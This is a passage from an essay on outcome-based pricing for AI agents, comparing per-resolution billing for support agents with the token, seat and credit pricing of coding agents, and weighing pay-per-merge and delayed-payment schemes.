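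Large vendors are moving toward outcome-based pricing. OpenAI has started to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems also have such offers, according to *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* by Constellation Research, which expects haggling over definitions. クラウド Watch's *Zendesk、ビジネス成果に直結する「Outcome AIプラットフォーム」を発表* (2026) reports that Zendesk announced a results-based plan called Zendesk Unlimited in November 2026.

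In an announcement by Salesforce (2025), an analyst at 451 Research said that most businesses still preferred licences to paying for outcomes, although interest in paying for outcomes was rising. One reason is that the bill is hard to predict when it depends on how many problems the agent resolves. Intercom responded by selling yearly bundles of resolutions, which a shop can use up at Christmas or spread over the year.

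### Why coding agents rarely charge per merged change

Makers of coding agents mostly haven't charged for results, even though coding agents produce more observable outcomes than support agents do. In 2025, GitHub sold Copilot to businesses by the seat, Anthropic sold Claude Code by subscription or by the token, and Cognition charged for Devin by a unit of computing effort. Salesforce charges for Help Agent by the resolution, but its coding tool, Agentforce Vibes, is available through credits that pay for actions, typically at ten cents per action.

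A vendor's incentive to prevent agent failures depends on how it charges. A vendor that charges per token earns revenue from both the failed attempt and the retry, so only the risk of losing the customer gives it a reason to avoid failures. Under a flat subscription, the vendor pays for the retry, so it has a reason to get the work right the first time, or at least to stop the user from asking again.

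The most obvious result to charge for would be a merged pull request, since both sides can see it and it has an exact date. But the buyer decides whether to merge and can read the code first. A company could reject the request, copy the change and pay nothing. This needn't be dishonest. Under a price per merge, Devin's vendor would have earned nothing for the two-line deletion that the crewAI project later accepted from a human developer.

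In customer support, by contrast, the business pays unless the customer objects, and it can't undo a resolution after reading it. This makes the vendor's income safer, but it also means the business is charged for errors the customer doesn't object to.

Merged changes also vary far more than support conversations do, since a change can be anything from a typo correction to a new payment system. A fixed price per merge would encourage the vendor to split large changes into small ones and to avoid difficult tasks. The vendor's costs would also depend on how readily the buyer accepts changes. If an attempt costs $8 to run, each merge costs the vendor about $10 when a project accepts 83% of the agent's pull requests and about $19 when it accepts 43%. Those were the highest and lowest merge rates among the agents Kraishan compared, though some of the difference probably came from the projects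 and the people who ran the agents.

Even a workable price per merge would reward getting code accepted, and merged code often contains unnoticed errors. Buyers could instead pay for code that passes their own tests, kept hidden from the agent. This would tie revenue to correctness on everything the buyer thought to test, but writing such tests can take as long as reviewing the code.

Another option is to pay half at the merge and the rest after 90 days without a revert or a bug traced to the change. The vendor would then lose money on some errors that nobody noticed at first. The vendor and the customer would still have to agree on what caused each bug, in code that other people and other agents had been changing for three months.
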